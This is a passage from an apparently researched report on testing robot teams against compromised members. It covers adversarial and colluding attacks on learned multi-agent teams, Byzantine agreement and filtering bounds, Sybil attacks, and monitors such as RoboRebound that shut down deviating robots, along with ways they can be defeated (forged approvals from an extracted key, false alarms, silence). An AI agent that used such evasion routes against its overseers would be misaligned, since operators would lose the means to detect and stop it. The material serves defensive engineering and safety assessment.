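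Win rates varied widely between maps, which the averages don't show. Under the Wolfpack attack, the standard team won 84.4% of battles on one map but only 10.4% on another. On the second map, the standard deviation between seeds was 14.3 points, larger than the average. Since a win rate can't fall below zero, some of the five teams must have won hardly any battles while at least one did much better. Listing the five results would have been clearer.

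The study sets an adversary budget, which limits what the adversary may do. On most maps, it allowed one or two attacks per battle, each lasting four time steps. But the researchers looked for the most effective settings on each map, so a low win rate on one map may partly reflect a larger budget. The trained team scored 93.4% against new examples of the kind of attack it had trained on. It also did best against the two older kinds of attack, which is encouraging, but a different adversary might find other weaknesses.

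UNIST, the South Korean university where the researchers work, presents the method as a tool for drone swarms and factory robots. Win rate would be a crude measure for either, because it counts a battle won with one survivor the same as a battle won with no losses. That difference would matter to an operator of real drones.

### Rewards in the collusion study

In *CAMA*, Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026) placed two, three or four malicious members in a StarCraft team and compared members that colluded with members that acted independently. They used four maps and five seeds. They define the team's loss as its expected return without the attack, which is the first of the two baselines, minus its expected return under attack. The return is the total reward over a battle, with later rewards counting for less.

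Their main results, however, are the adversary's rewards. On one map with two malicious members, the colluding pair earned 17.31, which is 5.6% more than the best independent pair's 16.39. Across all maps and numbers of malicious members, the strongest form of collusion earned between about 0.1% and 6.5% more than the best independent method. These rewards can be used to rank the attacks but not to work out how many battles were lost, and the results table has no entry for a team without malicious members.

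The second baseline, a test of the healthy soldiers without the malicious ones, is also missing. On one of the maps each side has eight soldiers, so four malicious members leave only four fighting for their own side. Those four would probably lose to eight opponents even if nobody sabotaged them. Without testing the smaller team, nobody can tell how much of the damage came from sabotage and how much from being outnumbered.

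More malicious agents did not always do more damage. With one of the independent methods, three malicious agents earned 18.28 on one map, while four earned 17.64. Niu and colleagues suggest that uncoordinated malicious agents can interfere with one another. A test with the largest permitted number of compromised robots may therefore miss the worst case, which could occur with fewer.

In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) attacked the messages one agent receives and measured the loss by the team's total reward in each episode. Some of the attacked teams did better than the undisturbed ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the teams were less well trained than they had assumed. A disturbance can break a poorly trained team's bad habit, so a small or negative loss may only mean that the baseline was weak. Studies that report a percentage loss should also report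 how well the undisturbed team performed.

### Why an average misleads when somebody is attacking

Average loss is a suitable measure for accidental disturbances, but an adversary can choose which disturbance to cause and when. Suppose an engineer tests 100 disturbances, of which 98 cause no loss and two leave both gates unguarded all night. The average loss is 2%, but an adversary who knows about those two will use one of them, and the loss will be 100%.

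A test report should therefore give the worst case found within a stated adversary budget. The budget covers how many robots the adversary controls and which ones, what it can change and by how much, how long the attack can last, and what the adversary knows about the team. Standen and colleagues assumed an adversary with full knowledge of the agents' programs to explore the worst case. Their new method caused the most damage in half of thirty scenarios, but older methods caused more in some of the others, so a tester who tries only one kind of attack will probably underestimate the loss.

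A better search may also find a more damaging disturbance, as SwarmFuzzBinary did, so the tester should report how many disturbances they tried and how they chose them. If the tester runs 2,000 disturbances once each and reports the worst result, that result may overstate the loss because of bad luck. Repeating the worst disturbance, perhaps 50 times with different random seeds, shows how much of the loss remains.

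Those repeats also show how much the results vary between runs. The average may be close to hardly any single run, as with the rail system that either ran at full capacity or jammed, so the report should also give the median, the worst run and the share of failed missions.

The last figure is the smallest number of compromised robots that ends the mission. It requires a definition of failure in advance. In the warehouse simulation, one robot that could not deliver did not reduce the number of items delivered, but two cut the total to 15 and three to 12. Two such robots would therefore end a mission that requires at least 20 items, while it would take three to end one that requires 13. The report should also identify the compromised robots, since a relay may matter more than several ordinary robots. If k robots end the mission in a test, any guarantee for the same conditions must have an F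 below k. A test in which k robots fail to end the mission proves much less, since a different set of k robots, or an attack at a different moment, might have ended it.

### A minimum test report

A test report should begin with the team, the mission's measure of success, the adversary budget and the number of runs. The table lists the minimum results the report needs. Harm includes injuries, collisions and every breach of a safety limit.

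| Result | Mission loss | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full healthy team | Output and its spread over runs | Harm that occurs without any attack |
| Smaller healthy team | Output with the affected robots removed | Harm with those robots removed |
| Each type of disturbance | R, FT and the share of failed missions | Number of runs with each kind of harm |
| Worst case found | Output when the tester repeats it: median and worst run | The most serious harm, and how often it recurs |
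| Course of the worst case | Depth, time to recover, level regained and area | When the harm began and how long it lasted |
| Smallest number of compromised robots | The number that ends the mission | The number that causes harm |

The tester has to search for the worst case twice, because the disturbance that reduces output the most may not be the one that hurts somebody. Measures of how far a disturbance spread, such as infectiousness, capture neither lost output nor harm to people, so they can go in an appendix.

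As with safety margins, adding the columns together would let a gain in one hide a loss in the other. Suppose a new rule makes all ten patrol robots stop whenever their positions look doubtful. The gates might then be unwatched for an extra 20 minutes a night, while runs in which a robot hits a worker fall from three in a hundred to none. The smallest numbers in the last row can also differ, since it may take three compromised robots to leave a gate unwatched but only one to hit a person.

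## How many compromised robots a team can tolerate

A team tolerates F compromised robots if a stated property holds no matter which robots are compromised, up to F of them, and no matter what they do. This guarantee must cover every possible attack, including those that nobody tried in testing.

F, the number of compromised robots a team can tolerate, means little unless the property to be preserved is also stated. Suppose five patrol robots stand at each gate and the property is "at least two honest robots at each gate". Three compromised robots cannot break it just by leaving their posts, even if all three were at the same gate, but four from the same gate can. If the property is "no robot hits a worker", one compromised robot can break it, so F is zero unless something else can stop that robot in time.

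### Agreement when robots may tell different stories

Many team decisions only work if the honest robots all make the same one, such as which gate to reinforce. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that n robots that do not sign their messages can be sure of agreeing only if

n ≥ 3F + 1

Ten robots can therefore tolerate three Byzantine members, while three robots cannot tolerate even one.

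In a team of three, one Byzantine robot can prevent the two honest robots from agreeing. Suppose robot A tells B and C which gate to reinforce, and B and C then tell each other what they heard. The honest robots must choose the same gate, and if A is honest, they must follow its instruction. If B hears "north" from A but C reports that A said "south", B cannot tell whether C is lying or A told them different things. B must go north in case A is honest. By the same reasoning, C must go south if it hears "south" from A and a report of "north" from B. A Byzantine A can therefore send the two honest robots to different gates by telling B "north" and C "south".

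A fourth robot, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each compare what A told them with what the other two say A told them, and follow the majority. If A is honest, at most one of the other three is lying, so each honest robot has at least two true reports out of three. If A is Byzantine, the other three are honest and all end up with the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. That decision may still be bad, since A can send all of them to the wrong gate.

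The bound assumes that every robot can message every other directly, that messages arrive within a known time, and that the receiver knows which robot sent each message. The bound no longer applies if robots sign their messages with a code that only the sender can produce and every teammate can check. Then C could not invent an instruction from A, and if A signed two conflicting instructions, B and C could discover the conflict by comparing them. But if messages can be delayed without limit, teammates cannot tell whether a silent robot is compromised or slow, and the team again needs 3F + 1 members, even with signatures.

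### Averaging without the extremes

Sometimes robots have to agree on a number, such as how far along an aisle they should meet. In one simple method, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. However, a single robot that never changes its value can pull all the others' values to its own.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a filtered version called W-MSR, short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. At each step, a robot does the following:

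1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values higher than its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Among the values lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and the ones it kept.

Suppose a robot's value is 5 metres and it receives the values 4, 5, 6 and 100. The average of all five numbers is 24. With F = 1, the robot discards 4 and 100 and averages the remaining 5, 5 and 6, which gives about 5.33.

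The robot does not need to know which neighbour is compromised. A false value above every honest one can survive the filter only if the robot has discarded F other values at least as high, which must also be false. That would require F + 1 compromised robots, but the guarantee covers at most F. The same applies at the low end, so an honest robot's value always stays within the range of the honest robots' starting values.

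A compromised robot can still have a lot of influence within the range of the honest robots' starting values. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 members in which the one with the most links was malicious. Under plain averaging, it pulled the others outside their starting range. Under W-MSR, they agreed on a value inside the range, but the malicious member could still choose which one. This hardly matters if the robots are agreeing on a meeting point in an aisle and the honest ones all start between the 4-metre and 6-metre marks, but if they start at opposite ends of an 80-metre aisle, the meeting point could be anywhere along it.

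### Which networks are robust enough

The filter can also discard too many honest values. In an example from LeBlanc and colleagues, eight robots form two groups of four, and each robot hears the other three in its group and two in the other group. The two groups start with different values. With F = 2, every robot discards both values from the other group as extreme, so the groups never agree, although all eight robots are honest. The network looks well connected, because splitting it would require removing five robots.

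LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a different measure. A group of robots is r-reachable if at least one of its members hears at least r robots outside the group. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of its robots, at least one group is r-reachable. In the example, no robot hears more than two members of the other group, so the network is not 3-robust.

W-MSR leads the honest robots to agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest robot hears more than F compromised ones. In a network this robust, for any two separate groups of robots, some robot in one of them hears at least 2F + 1 robots outside its group. Even if F of these are compromised and the filter discards F values, at least one honest value from outside remains and draws the group towards the others. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience* (2022),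 for every F above zero, W-MSR fails in some 2F-robust network. The survey treats the stronger condition as a trade-off for a rule that is easy to compute.

Suppose ten robots are all within range of one another. Of any two non-overlapping groups, the smaller has at most five members, and each member is within range of at least five robots outside the group. The network is therefore 5-robust, which is the maximum for ten robots. Setting 2F + 1 = 5 gives F = 2.

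This figure is cautious because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exact condition for Byzantine robots is that the network of honest robots be (F + 1)-robust on its own. If any three of the ten robots are Byzantine, the other seven still form a 4-robust network, so F = 3, as in the classical bound. If compromised robots can only broadcast, so that every teammate hears the same false value, another condition from LeBlanc and colleagues gives F = 4. The same ten robots can tolerate two, three or four compromised members, depending on which condition the engineer checks and what behaviour it allows for.

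Checking the robustness of an arbitrary network is slow. With ten robots, there are 28,501 ways to pick two separate groups, and with twenty there are about 1.7 billion. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every large network. Building in robustness from the start is easier. If a new robot joins an r-robust network and hears at least r of its members, the larger network is also r-robust. The patrol could start with five robots in range of one another, which form a 3-robust network, and require each new robot to hear at least three existing members. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

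### What the patrol loses by spreading out

A patrol watching two gates cannot always keep all its robots in range of one another. Suppose the five robots at each gate can all communicate with one another, but shelving blocks some of the links between the gates. The table shows how F falls under the (2F + 1) condition.

| Robots at the other gate that each robot can hear | Robustness of the network | F |
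| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | The gates cannot agree even if all the robots are honest. |

A robot in the fourth row still receives messages from six teammates, but the condition no longer guarantees that the team can tolerate even one compromised robot. An operator who tested the team in an open hall would have found that it could tolerate two (F = 2).

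LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the honest robots still reach agreement when links come and go, as long as the network repeatedly becomes robust enough, with a limit on the time in between. In their simulation, about half the links were missing in nine steps out of ten, which only slowed agreement. The patrol could therefore exchange values when robots meet to swap posts, as long as the decision can wait.

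Robots can also choose positions that help keep their network resilient. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) gives a method for choosing positions that make resilient information exchange most likely when links are uncertain. REACT Lab describes a controller that keeps the network resilient while the team moves and avoids collisions. These aims can conflict, for example when robots have to split up around a large obstacle or pass through a narrow corridor. An alternative version of the controller lets the team briefly give up some resilience, but this may leave it vulnerable if there is a compromised robot on the far side of the obstacle.

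### Hostile robots in swarm experiments

The network conditions limit a compromised robot's influence but leave the robot in the team. A group of researchers in Brussels has tried to remove such robots using smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep copies of and none can alter alone. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018) first demonstrated the method in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, where it clearly outperformed an existing one when the swarm contained Byzantine robots.

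Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo added a payment system in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023). Real and simulated robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the share of white ones. The task stands in for problems such as measuring the average radiation at a contaminated site, the example in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*. A robot must deposit tokens to submit an estimate, and it earns tokens only if the estimate is close to the swarm's. A robot that keeps sending false estimates runs out of tokens and can no longer take part. The scheme needs extra processing power, memory and disk space, which the trade site Rocking Robots describes as manageable.

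*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) found that this scheme needs enough honest robots at the start. In simulation, eight robots estimated how much of a floor was white, and new robots could join them. The correct answer was 25%. When a new Byzantine robot, which always reported 0%, joined a healthy swarm every two minutes, the swarm still estimated correctly. When half the original robots were Byzantine, the swarm never recovered, even though only honest robots joined. The smart contract accepted only estimates within 10 percentage points of the current average, so once that average had moved towards zero, it rejected accurate estimates. Byzantine robots could also drag the average down by keeping their reports just inside the limit.

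In Zakir and colleagues' own method, robots vote by submitting lists of suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. A newcomer can vote only after it has contributed a set number of valid estimates. The researchers compared requirements of ten estimates and one, using swarms that began with 12 robots and ten simulated runs per setting. They tested crude Byzantine robots, which always reported 0%, and subtle ones, which reported slightly less than the average.

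| Situation | Result when newcomers needed ten estimates | Result when newcomers needed one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byzantine robots are present from the start | The vote removed more of the subtle ones, and fewer honest robots than with the shorter wait when the Byzantine robots were crude. | The vote removed more honest robots, and the estimates varied more when the Byzantine robots were crude. |
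| Byzantine robots invade a healthy swarm | They reached up to 80% of the swarm, then fell below 33%. | They reached up to 100%, and their number stayed high. |
| Each newcomer has a 50% chance of being Byzantine | The swarm almost doubled by the end, with hardly any subtle Byzantine robots left. | More Byzantine robots remained. |

The longer wait clearly helped, but the recovery from 80% looks better than it would in a continuing attack, because no new Byzantine robots joined during the last 15 minutes of each run. The votes also removed many honest robots, especially in the third situation. The white tiles lay in clusters, so an honest robot could have an unusual estimate because of where it had driven. Removing honest robots can also stop the blockchain from adding new records, which halts further votes. Zakir and colleagues also ran each of the four combinations of waiting time and Byzantine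 behaviour once with eight real robots, and the swarm shrank roughly as it had in simulation.

These results do not establish a value for F, because the hostile robots followed only two fixed strategies. However, the voting rule sets an upper limit of five if all 12 original robots can vote, because six colluding robots could put any honest robot on half the lists and have it removed.

Reaching agreement also takes time. *Swarm Oracle* measures how long each agreement takes and how many reports the robots have to submit. The paper varies the number of attackers among 12 physical robots and simulates longer runs with four. Timing a patrol robot's agreements in the same way would show how long it spends confirming a sighting while a gate is waiting.

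### One robot with several names

All these limits are numbers of robots, but a robot receiving radio messages counts senders by name. In a Sybil attack, one compromised robot transmits under several names, so a rule designed to tolerate one dishonest robot may fail because that robot appears to be three.

In the earlier example, the robot at 5 metres heard 4, 5, 6 and 100. If the single compromised robot uses three names, the honest robot hears 4, 5, 6, 100, 100 and 100. With F = 1, it discards the 4 and only one of the false values, and the average of the rest and its own value of 5 is 43.2. False names can change the result of a vote in the same way, and they can make an empty gate look well guarded.

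A team with fixed membership can give each robot a secret key and ignore any name without one, though an adversary who obtains several keys can still use several names. A swarm open to anyone's robots cannot hand out all its keys in advance. Zakir and colleagues limit how quickly new members can enter and make them wait before they vote. This slows an adversary who uses several names, but it does not show whether two names belong to one machine.

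Radio measurements can help detect a single transmitter posing as several robots. A signal reaches a robot both directly and by bouncing off walls and shelves, and the pattern depends on where the transmitter is. Gandhi and colleagues describe methods in which a robot spins in a circle, measures the incoming signals from many angles and turns them into a fingerprint for each sender. If three supposed robots have the same fingerprint, they are probably one transmitter. In the warehouse, a patrol robot could then count the three as one before it applies the filter.

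REACT Lab's robots also share their opinions about which senders are genuine. When they use the opinions of teammates they already trust, the time they need to judge everyone stays constant as the team grows, instead of growing with the logarithm of the team's size. The lab also simulated traffic reports from a crowd that included many false identities, and its two methods still predicted the traffic accurately.

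A fingerprint only helps with counting robots. A compromised robot that uses a single name has a normal fingerprint, and two honest robots parked side by side might look like one. Spinning also takes time away from patrolling.

### Why agreement does not keep robots apart

Methods for Byzantine agreement come from computer networks, where a compromised machine can do harm only through its messages, so the other machines are safe once they ignore those messages. In a team of ten robots, nine honest robots can agree on a meeting point and ignore every message from the tenth, but the tenth can still drive into a worker.

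One standard protection in such networks is to run several copies of a program and follow the majority. Gandhi and colleagues explain that this suits robots badly. If all the copies are on one robot, an adversary who gets hold of it can compromise them all. If they are on different robots, each robot has to wait for radio messages before it can steer, and it might crash when the connection drops, even without an adversary. They also cite a flocking method that withstands F compromised robots, but it requires 4F + 1 members and assumes that the compromised robots move as the team agreed.

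Engineers usually keep robots apart with a rule about motion. A control barrier function is a number h, calculated from the robots' positions, that is zero or more when they are safe. For robots i and j, which must stay at least a distance D apart, it can be

h = |x_i − x_j| − D

where x_i and x_j are their positions. The separation condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. In words, the closer the robots are to the minimum distance, the more slowly they may approach each other. At the minimum distance, the permitted approach speed is zero, so robots that obey the condition and start far enough apart never get too close.

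The condition limits the two robots' speeds jointly, so the work of meeting it has to be divided between them. In a 2017 study, Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt gave each robot a share based on how well it can accelerate and brake. Two identical robots each take half, which works as long as both do their share.

Suppose two robots face each other in an aisle, D is 1 metre and γ is 1 per second. One is compromised and drives towards the other at a steady 2 metres per second. The table compares what the honest robot does if it takes only its half of the responsibility with what it must do to satisfy the condition alone.

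| Distance between the robots | Permitted closing speed | Honest robot doing its half | Honest robot doing all the avoiding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m | 2 m/s | May approach at 1 m/s | Stands still |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | May approach at 0.5 m/s | Retreats at 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m/s | Stands still | Retreats at 2 m/s |

In the third column, the compromised robot hits the honest one even though the honest robot follows its rule exactly. Even when the two are closer than the minimum distance, the honest robot's half of the rule makes it back away at no more than half a metre a second.

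An honest robot can avoid a compromised one without its cooperation only if it can measure the other's real position and speed, can reverse at 2 metres a second, and has free space behind it. A wall, a worker or another robot may block its retreat. Even if the retreat succeeds, the compromised robot has forced an honest guard to leave its post, and it could do the same to the next one.

### Shutting a compromised robot down in time

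Gandhi and colleagues developed RoboRebound to limit how long a compromised robot can drive badly when nobody can prevent it from doing so. The robot may send false messages or drive the wrong way for a short time, but it then loses control of its motors and radio. The researchers call this property bounded-time interaction.

Each robot gets two small extra processors. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, the other between the main computer and the motors and radio. Both run fixed programs, which an adversary cannot change by reprogramming the main computer. They keep a running mathematical summary of everything that passes through them, so if the main computer later alters its record, the record will no longer match the summary.

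The robots then check one another. Every few seconds, a robot sends its recent record to nearby teammates. A teammate feeds the recorded sensor readings and messages into its own copy of the control program and compares the results with what the robot did. If they match, it sends back a token valid for a limited time. The processor in front of the motors needs valid tokens from F + 1 different teammates. Since at most F teammates can be compromised, at least one honest robot must have approved the record. If the tokens run out, the processor puts the robot into a safe mode, for instance by switching off its motors.

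In this state the processor also stops passing on radio messages, so the stopped robot cannot anchor its teammates by continuing to signal.

Gandhi and colleagues tested RoboRebound in a simulation of 25 robots that had to travel to a destination together. After 15 seconds, one robot was compromised and began to send false positions in its teammates' names. Without RoboRebound, these messages made the way appear blocked, and the other robots were still staying away from the destination when the 150-second run ended. With RoboRebound, the compromised robot briefly disturbed the formation before the system shut it down, and the others finished roughly where they would have without an attack. In simulations of RoboRebound's overhead, which used up to 324 robots, no robots crashed and the system never shut down an uncompromised one.

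The overhead seems modest:

- The two processors cost about €3 each, and their programs have 106 and 145 lines of code, few enough for someone to check closely.
- With F = 3 and ten teammates in range, the busier processor used at most 17.3% of its capacity and the other 6.0%.
- Each robot's record grew by about 0.8 kilobytes a second in a flock of 25, but the robot can delete old parts once its teammates have approved them.
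- The checks used more radio capacity than the flocking messages themselves, and the amount grows with F because each robot sends its record to F + 1 teammates.

The researchers measured the load on the two processors using real hardware, but the complete system ran only in simulation.

The time limit is the main weakness. The simulated robots requested checks every four seconds, and a token must last longer than that, so the guaranteed limit is more than four seconds. At 8 metres a second, the speed of Ocado's warehouse robots, a compromised robot could travel over 32 metres in that time. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could do lasting damage before it shuts down, and suggest keeping more distance between robots.

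RoboRebound also needs honest teammates nearby. In a team of ten within range, an honest robot has nine teammates. If F of them are compromised and refuse to approve it, the robot must get F + 1 tokens from the remaining 9 − F, which is possible for F up to 4. If the patrol splits and the five robots at one gate lose contact with the rest, that limit falls to 1. With F set to 2 and both compromised robots at that gate, an honest robot there could get only two of the three tokens it needs, and the system would shut it down.

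None of the checks catch a robot that steers correctly by false satellite signals or accurately repeats a false report. The method also requires a control program that always gives the same output for the same input, which rules out most planners based on language models. Finally, all the processors in a team share one master key. Gandhi and colleagues assume that an adversary cannot extract it, but an adversary who did could forge approvals for every robot.

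### What each guarantee covers

The table applies the guarantees to the ten-robot patrol, assuming all its robots are in range of one another. For RoboRebound, F is the maximum number of compromised teammates an honest robot can have without losing its own tokens.

| Guarantee | What holds with up to F compromised robots | What they can still do | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement through W-MSR | The honest robots settle on one value within their starting range. | Choose the value within that range, leave a gate or hit somebody. | 2, or up to 4 under other conditions |
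| Separation with shared avoidance | Nothing, if the other robot does not do its half. | Drive into an honest robot. | 0 |
| Separation with full avoidance | An honest robot stays out of reach if it is fast enough and has room. | Chase guards from their posts or hit a person. | Depends on speeds and space |
| Limited exposure through RoboRebound | A robot that departs from its program loses its motors and radio within a fixed time. | Do damage before then, and block an aisle afterwards. | 4 |

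An F of 4 is therefore not necessarily safer than an F of 2, because the two values apply to different properties. Neither value measures how likely an adversary is to compromise more robots than that. A corrupted update that reaches all ten robots exceeds every F in the table.

Each guarantee can cover some cases that the others miss. An honest robot that does all the avoiding may run out of space if a compromised one keeps chasing it, but RoboRebound limits how long the chase can last. If the compromised robot drives at 2 metres a second and shuts down within five seconds, the honest robot needs at most 10 metres of free space behind it. A worker in the same aisle may not be able to back away at 2 metres a second, so the patrol would have to keep its robots more than 10 metres from people or make them drive more slowly.

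## Safety requirements and evidence for a whole team

A robot patrol that can tolerate two compromised robots may still be unfit for its job. Its operator also has to decide which harms the team must never cause, how long a gate may go unwatched, and what the robots should do if the adversary compromises a third robot. The operator should put these decisions in a written requirement for the whole team before testing begins.

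### The five parts of a group requirement

Such a requirement needs an adversary budget, a set of safe joint states, limits on how likely and how long a violation may be, a minimum mission output, and a fallback, which is what the team does when it cannot meet the rest. The limit on probability has to hold for each attack separately, not on average. If B is the set of attacks within the budget and ε is the permitted probability of harm, the requirement is

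P(harm | a) ≤ ε, for every attack a in B

The table shows how an operator might fill in the five parts for the warehouse. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | Requirement for the ten-robot patrol |
| --- | --- |
| Adversary budget | The adversary controls up to two robots of its choice, which may send any message and drive anywhere. It can also block the team's radio for ten minutes a night. It does not control the planner or the software updates. |
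| Safe joint states | Each gate has at least two honest robots or a guard. Every worker has a clear way out. No robot touches a person. |
| Permitted violations | A gate may be short of robots for five minutes at a time. Robots may block a way out for ten seconds. On a night with an attack, the probability that a robot touches a person is at most one in 1,000. |
| Minimum output | Honest robots or guards watch each gate for at least 90% of an eight-hour night. |
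| Fallback | If the team cannot confirm its numbers at the gates within one minute, it calls the guards, who reach both gates within four minutes. Robots in the aisles drive to marked bays, and robots at the gates hold the doors open. |

The time limits have to be consistent. One minute to notice the problem and four for the guards to arrive add up to five minutes, the longest a gate may be short of guards. If the guards needed ten minutes to arrive, the operator would have to permit a longer violation or find closer guards.

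The robots also can't count their honest teammates directly, because a compromised robot may look like an honest one. To be sure of two honest robots, a gate needs 2 + F robots, so the two gates together need 4 + 2F. That leaves 6 − 2F of the ten free to charge. Two robots can charge at once if F = 2, and none can if F = 3. F = 4 would require a team of twelve.

The limit on touching people is the hardest to test. To be 95% confident that the probability of contact is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without contact, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. Those runs cover only one attack, but the requirement applies to every attack in the budget. It may be easier to show that the motors cannot drive a robot fast enough to injure anyone, whatever messages it receives.

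### Choosing a fallback

The simplest fallback is to stop every robot. This works well in a wide, empty aisle but is dangerous when the robots are supporting a load or blocking someone's way. A drone has to land before it can safely switch off, and at Docklands most of the swarm came down in the water because it was ordered to hold position in strong wind. Robots that stop in a fire exit trap the people behind them. If four robots are carrying a tank of acid and one stops a moment before the others, the tank may tip.

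The fallback therefore has to name a safe end state, such as landed in an empty area, parked clear of the exits, or with the load on the floor. It also has to start early enough to reach that state. A drone three minutes from its landing area must start its fallback while it has more than three minutes of flight left.

Isolating suspected robots lets the rest of the team keep working, but each honest robot isolated by mistake reduces the team's reserve. Suppose the patrol is set up for F = 2 and an adversary tricks it into isolating two honest robots. Eight robots are left, two of them compromised, and all eight have to stay at the gates. If the patrol isolates a third honest robot, it can no longer guarantee two honest robots at each gate. Isolated robots also need somewhere to go so that they do not block an aisle.

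A team can instead shrink its mission. The patrol might give up its hourly check of the loading bay and use those robots at the gates. The operator has to decide beforehand which duties the team can drop, since a compromised robot might otherwise cause the others to abandon an important one.

Handing over to people works only if enough of them are free, as Waymo's backlog of requests in San Francisco showed. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes limits for a swarm that runs a public cloakroom. One trained person monitors between 5 and 20 robots, and fewer than five robots may ask for human help at the same time. By this standard, a warehouse with 100 robots would need at least five people on duty. It would also need a rule for the fifth robot that needs help, which might have to park and wait.

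The robots must be able to start their fallback without a working radio, whichever fallback the operator chooses. If only half the patrol hears the order to clear the aisles, some robots will be parking while others drive at full speed. A default behaviour can prevent this. For example, a robot that has heard from no teammate for ten seconds could slow down and drive to its bay.

### How an adversary could use false alarms

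A fallback gives an adversary a new way to end the mission. If any robot can stop the whole team, an adversary who compromises one robot can stop the team at any time. The invented requirement allows 48 minutes without a proper watch in each eight-hour night. If each false alarm leaves the gates without a proper watch for the four minutes the guards take to arrive, and the robots then resume their posts, twelve alarms use up the allowance. A thirteenth breaks the requirement, even though nobody has damaged a robot or hurt anyone.

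Applying RoboRebound's rule of F + 1 approvals to alarms solves this problem and also reduces accidental stops. Suppose each of ten robots independently raises a false alarm on 2% of nights. The team stops on 18% of nights if one alarm is enough, but on fewer than 0.1% if three robots must raise alarms on the same night. Smoke or glare that affects several robots at once would raise the second figure.

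But compromised robots can also keep quiet about a real emergency. If two robots may stay silent, five must see a fire to guarantee three honest reports. In general, the emergency needs 2F + 1 witnesses. With only four robots at each gate, the team could ignore a real fire because only two honest robots reported it.

The patrol could avoid this by separating local stops from team-wide ones. A robot that senses a person in its path should stop without waiting for approval, and a single report of fire should be enough to call a guard. The vote would apply only to stopping all ten robots. A compromised robot could still waste the guards' time, so the operator would have to count false calls and investigate any robot that makes several.

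### The checklist for safe swarms

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) lists ten questions that engineers should answer before deploying a swarm. It applies them to an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that measure pollution in a harbour and show their readings with coloured lights.

| Question | Evidence or safeguard for the harbour swarm |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Is the use ethical? | Published guidance on robot ethics, and work with local users |
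| 2. Is it legal? | Compliance with environmental, harbour and safety rules, and perhaps insurance |
| 3. Can someone analyse failures? | Recent recordings from the robots or from outside cameras |
| 4. Can users prevent unwanted behaviour? | A broadcast message that stops the swarm and gathers it in one area for collection |
| 5. Can one robot cause physical harm? | Trials around boats and wildlife; robots switch off when they fail |
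| 6. Can the swarm cause physical harm? | Wildlife studies, and program rules against crowding |
| 7. Can one robot's behaviour make operation unsafe? | Thorough tests, with formal verification where possible |
| 8. Can a failure of the swarm's behaviour make operation unsafe? | Formal verification, or thorough tests in simulation and in reality |
| 9. Can someone hack a robot? | A minimal design with secure communication, programs and sensors |
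| 10. Can someone subvert the swarm? | A signature that identifies members, and a light that shows how confident the swarm is |

The checklist's main strength is that it has separate questions about one robot and the whole swarm. An engineer who has shown that one floating robot cannot damage a boat still has to ask what 100 of them would do in the same corner of the harbour. Hunt and Hauert also want engineers to check that a warehouse swarm does not block exit routes.

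The answers can conflict, though. The stop message in question 4 sends all the robots to one area, but a swarm gathering in one place could damage boats (question 6), so the collection area would have to be somewhere boats never go. The message also travels through the swarm, so a compromised robot might fail to pass it on or start a false one. A signed message sent directly to every robot would be safer.

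Questions 9 and 10 of the checklist deal with deliberate attack, and Hunt and Hauert consider both planted robots and fake pollutants. Signatures can expose a robot planted from outside, but a compromised team member already has a valid signature. Signatures do not help against fake pollutants either, because the robots' readings would be genuine. The checklist also has no adversary budget or numerical limits, so two engineers could give satisfactory answers to question 10 based on very different evidence. Hunt and Hauert call the checklist preliminary, and it seems most useful for finding hazards that a numerical requirement should then cover.

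### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

AERoS is more detailed. It adapts a safety process for machine learning to swarms, and it has six stages:

1. Engineers describe the swarm, its surroundings and its intended behaviour, and identify hazards for the swarm as a whole.
2. They write safety requirements with numbers, which they check by expert review and simulation.
3. They decide which environments, faults and measurements the tests must include.
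4. They design the individual robots' behaviour and record why the swarm should meet the requirements.
5. They verify each requirement by a suitable method, such as physical tests for a faulty wheel or a probabilistic model for the time robots spend standing still.
6. They test the real swarm in realistic conditions, with a way to shut all of it down, and record where they expect reality to differ from the earlier tests.

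At each stage, the engineers also write an argument that links the evidence to a safety claim. Together the six arguments form a safety case, which an outsider can examine.

For the cloakroom, Abeywickrama and colleagues set requirements for normal operation, stated faults and the worst acceptable case. The swarm must have fewer than one collision a day at over 0.5 metres a second when there are no faults, and fewer than two when there are. Robots within 3 metres of a guest must travel at less than 0.25 metres a second. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time, and that number must not rise by 10% or more when half the robots have lost half their wheels.

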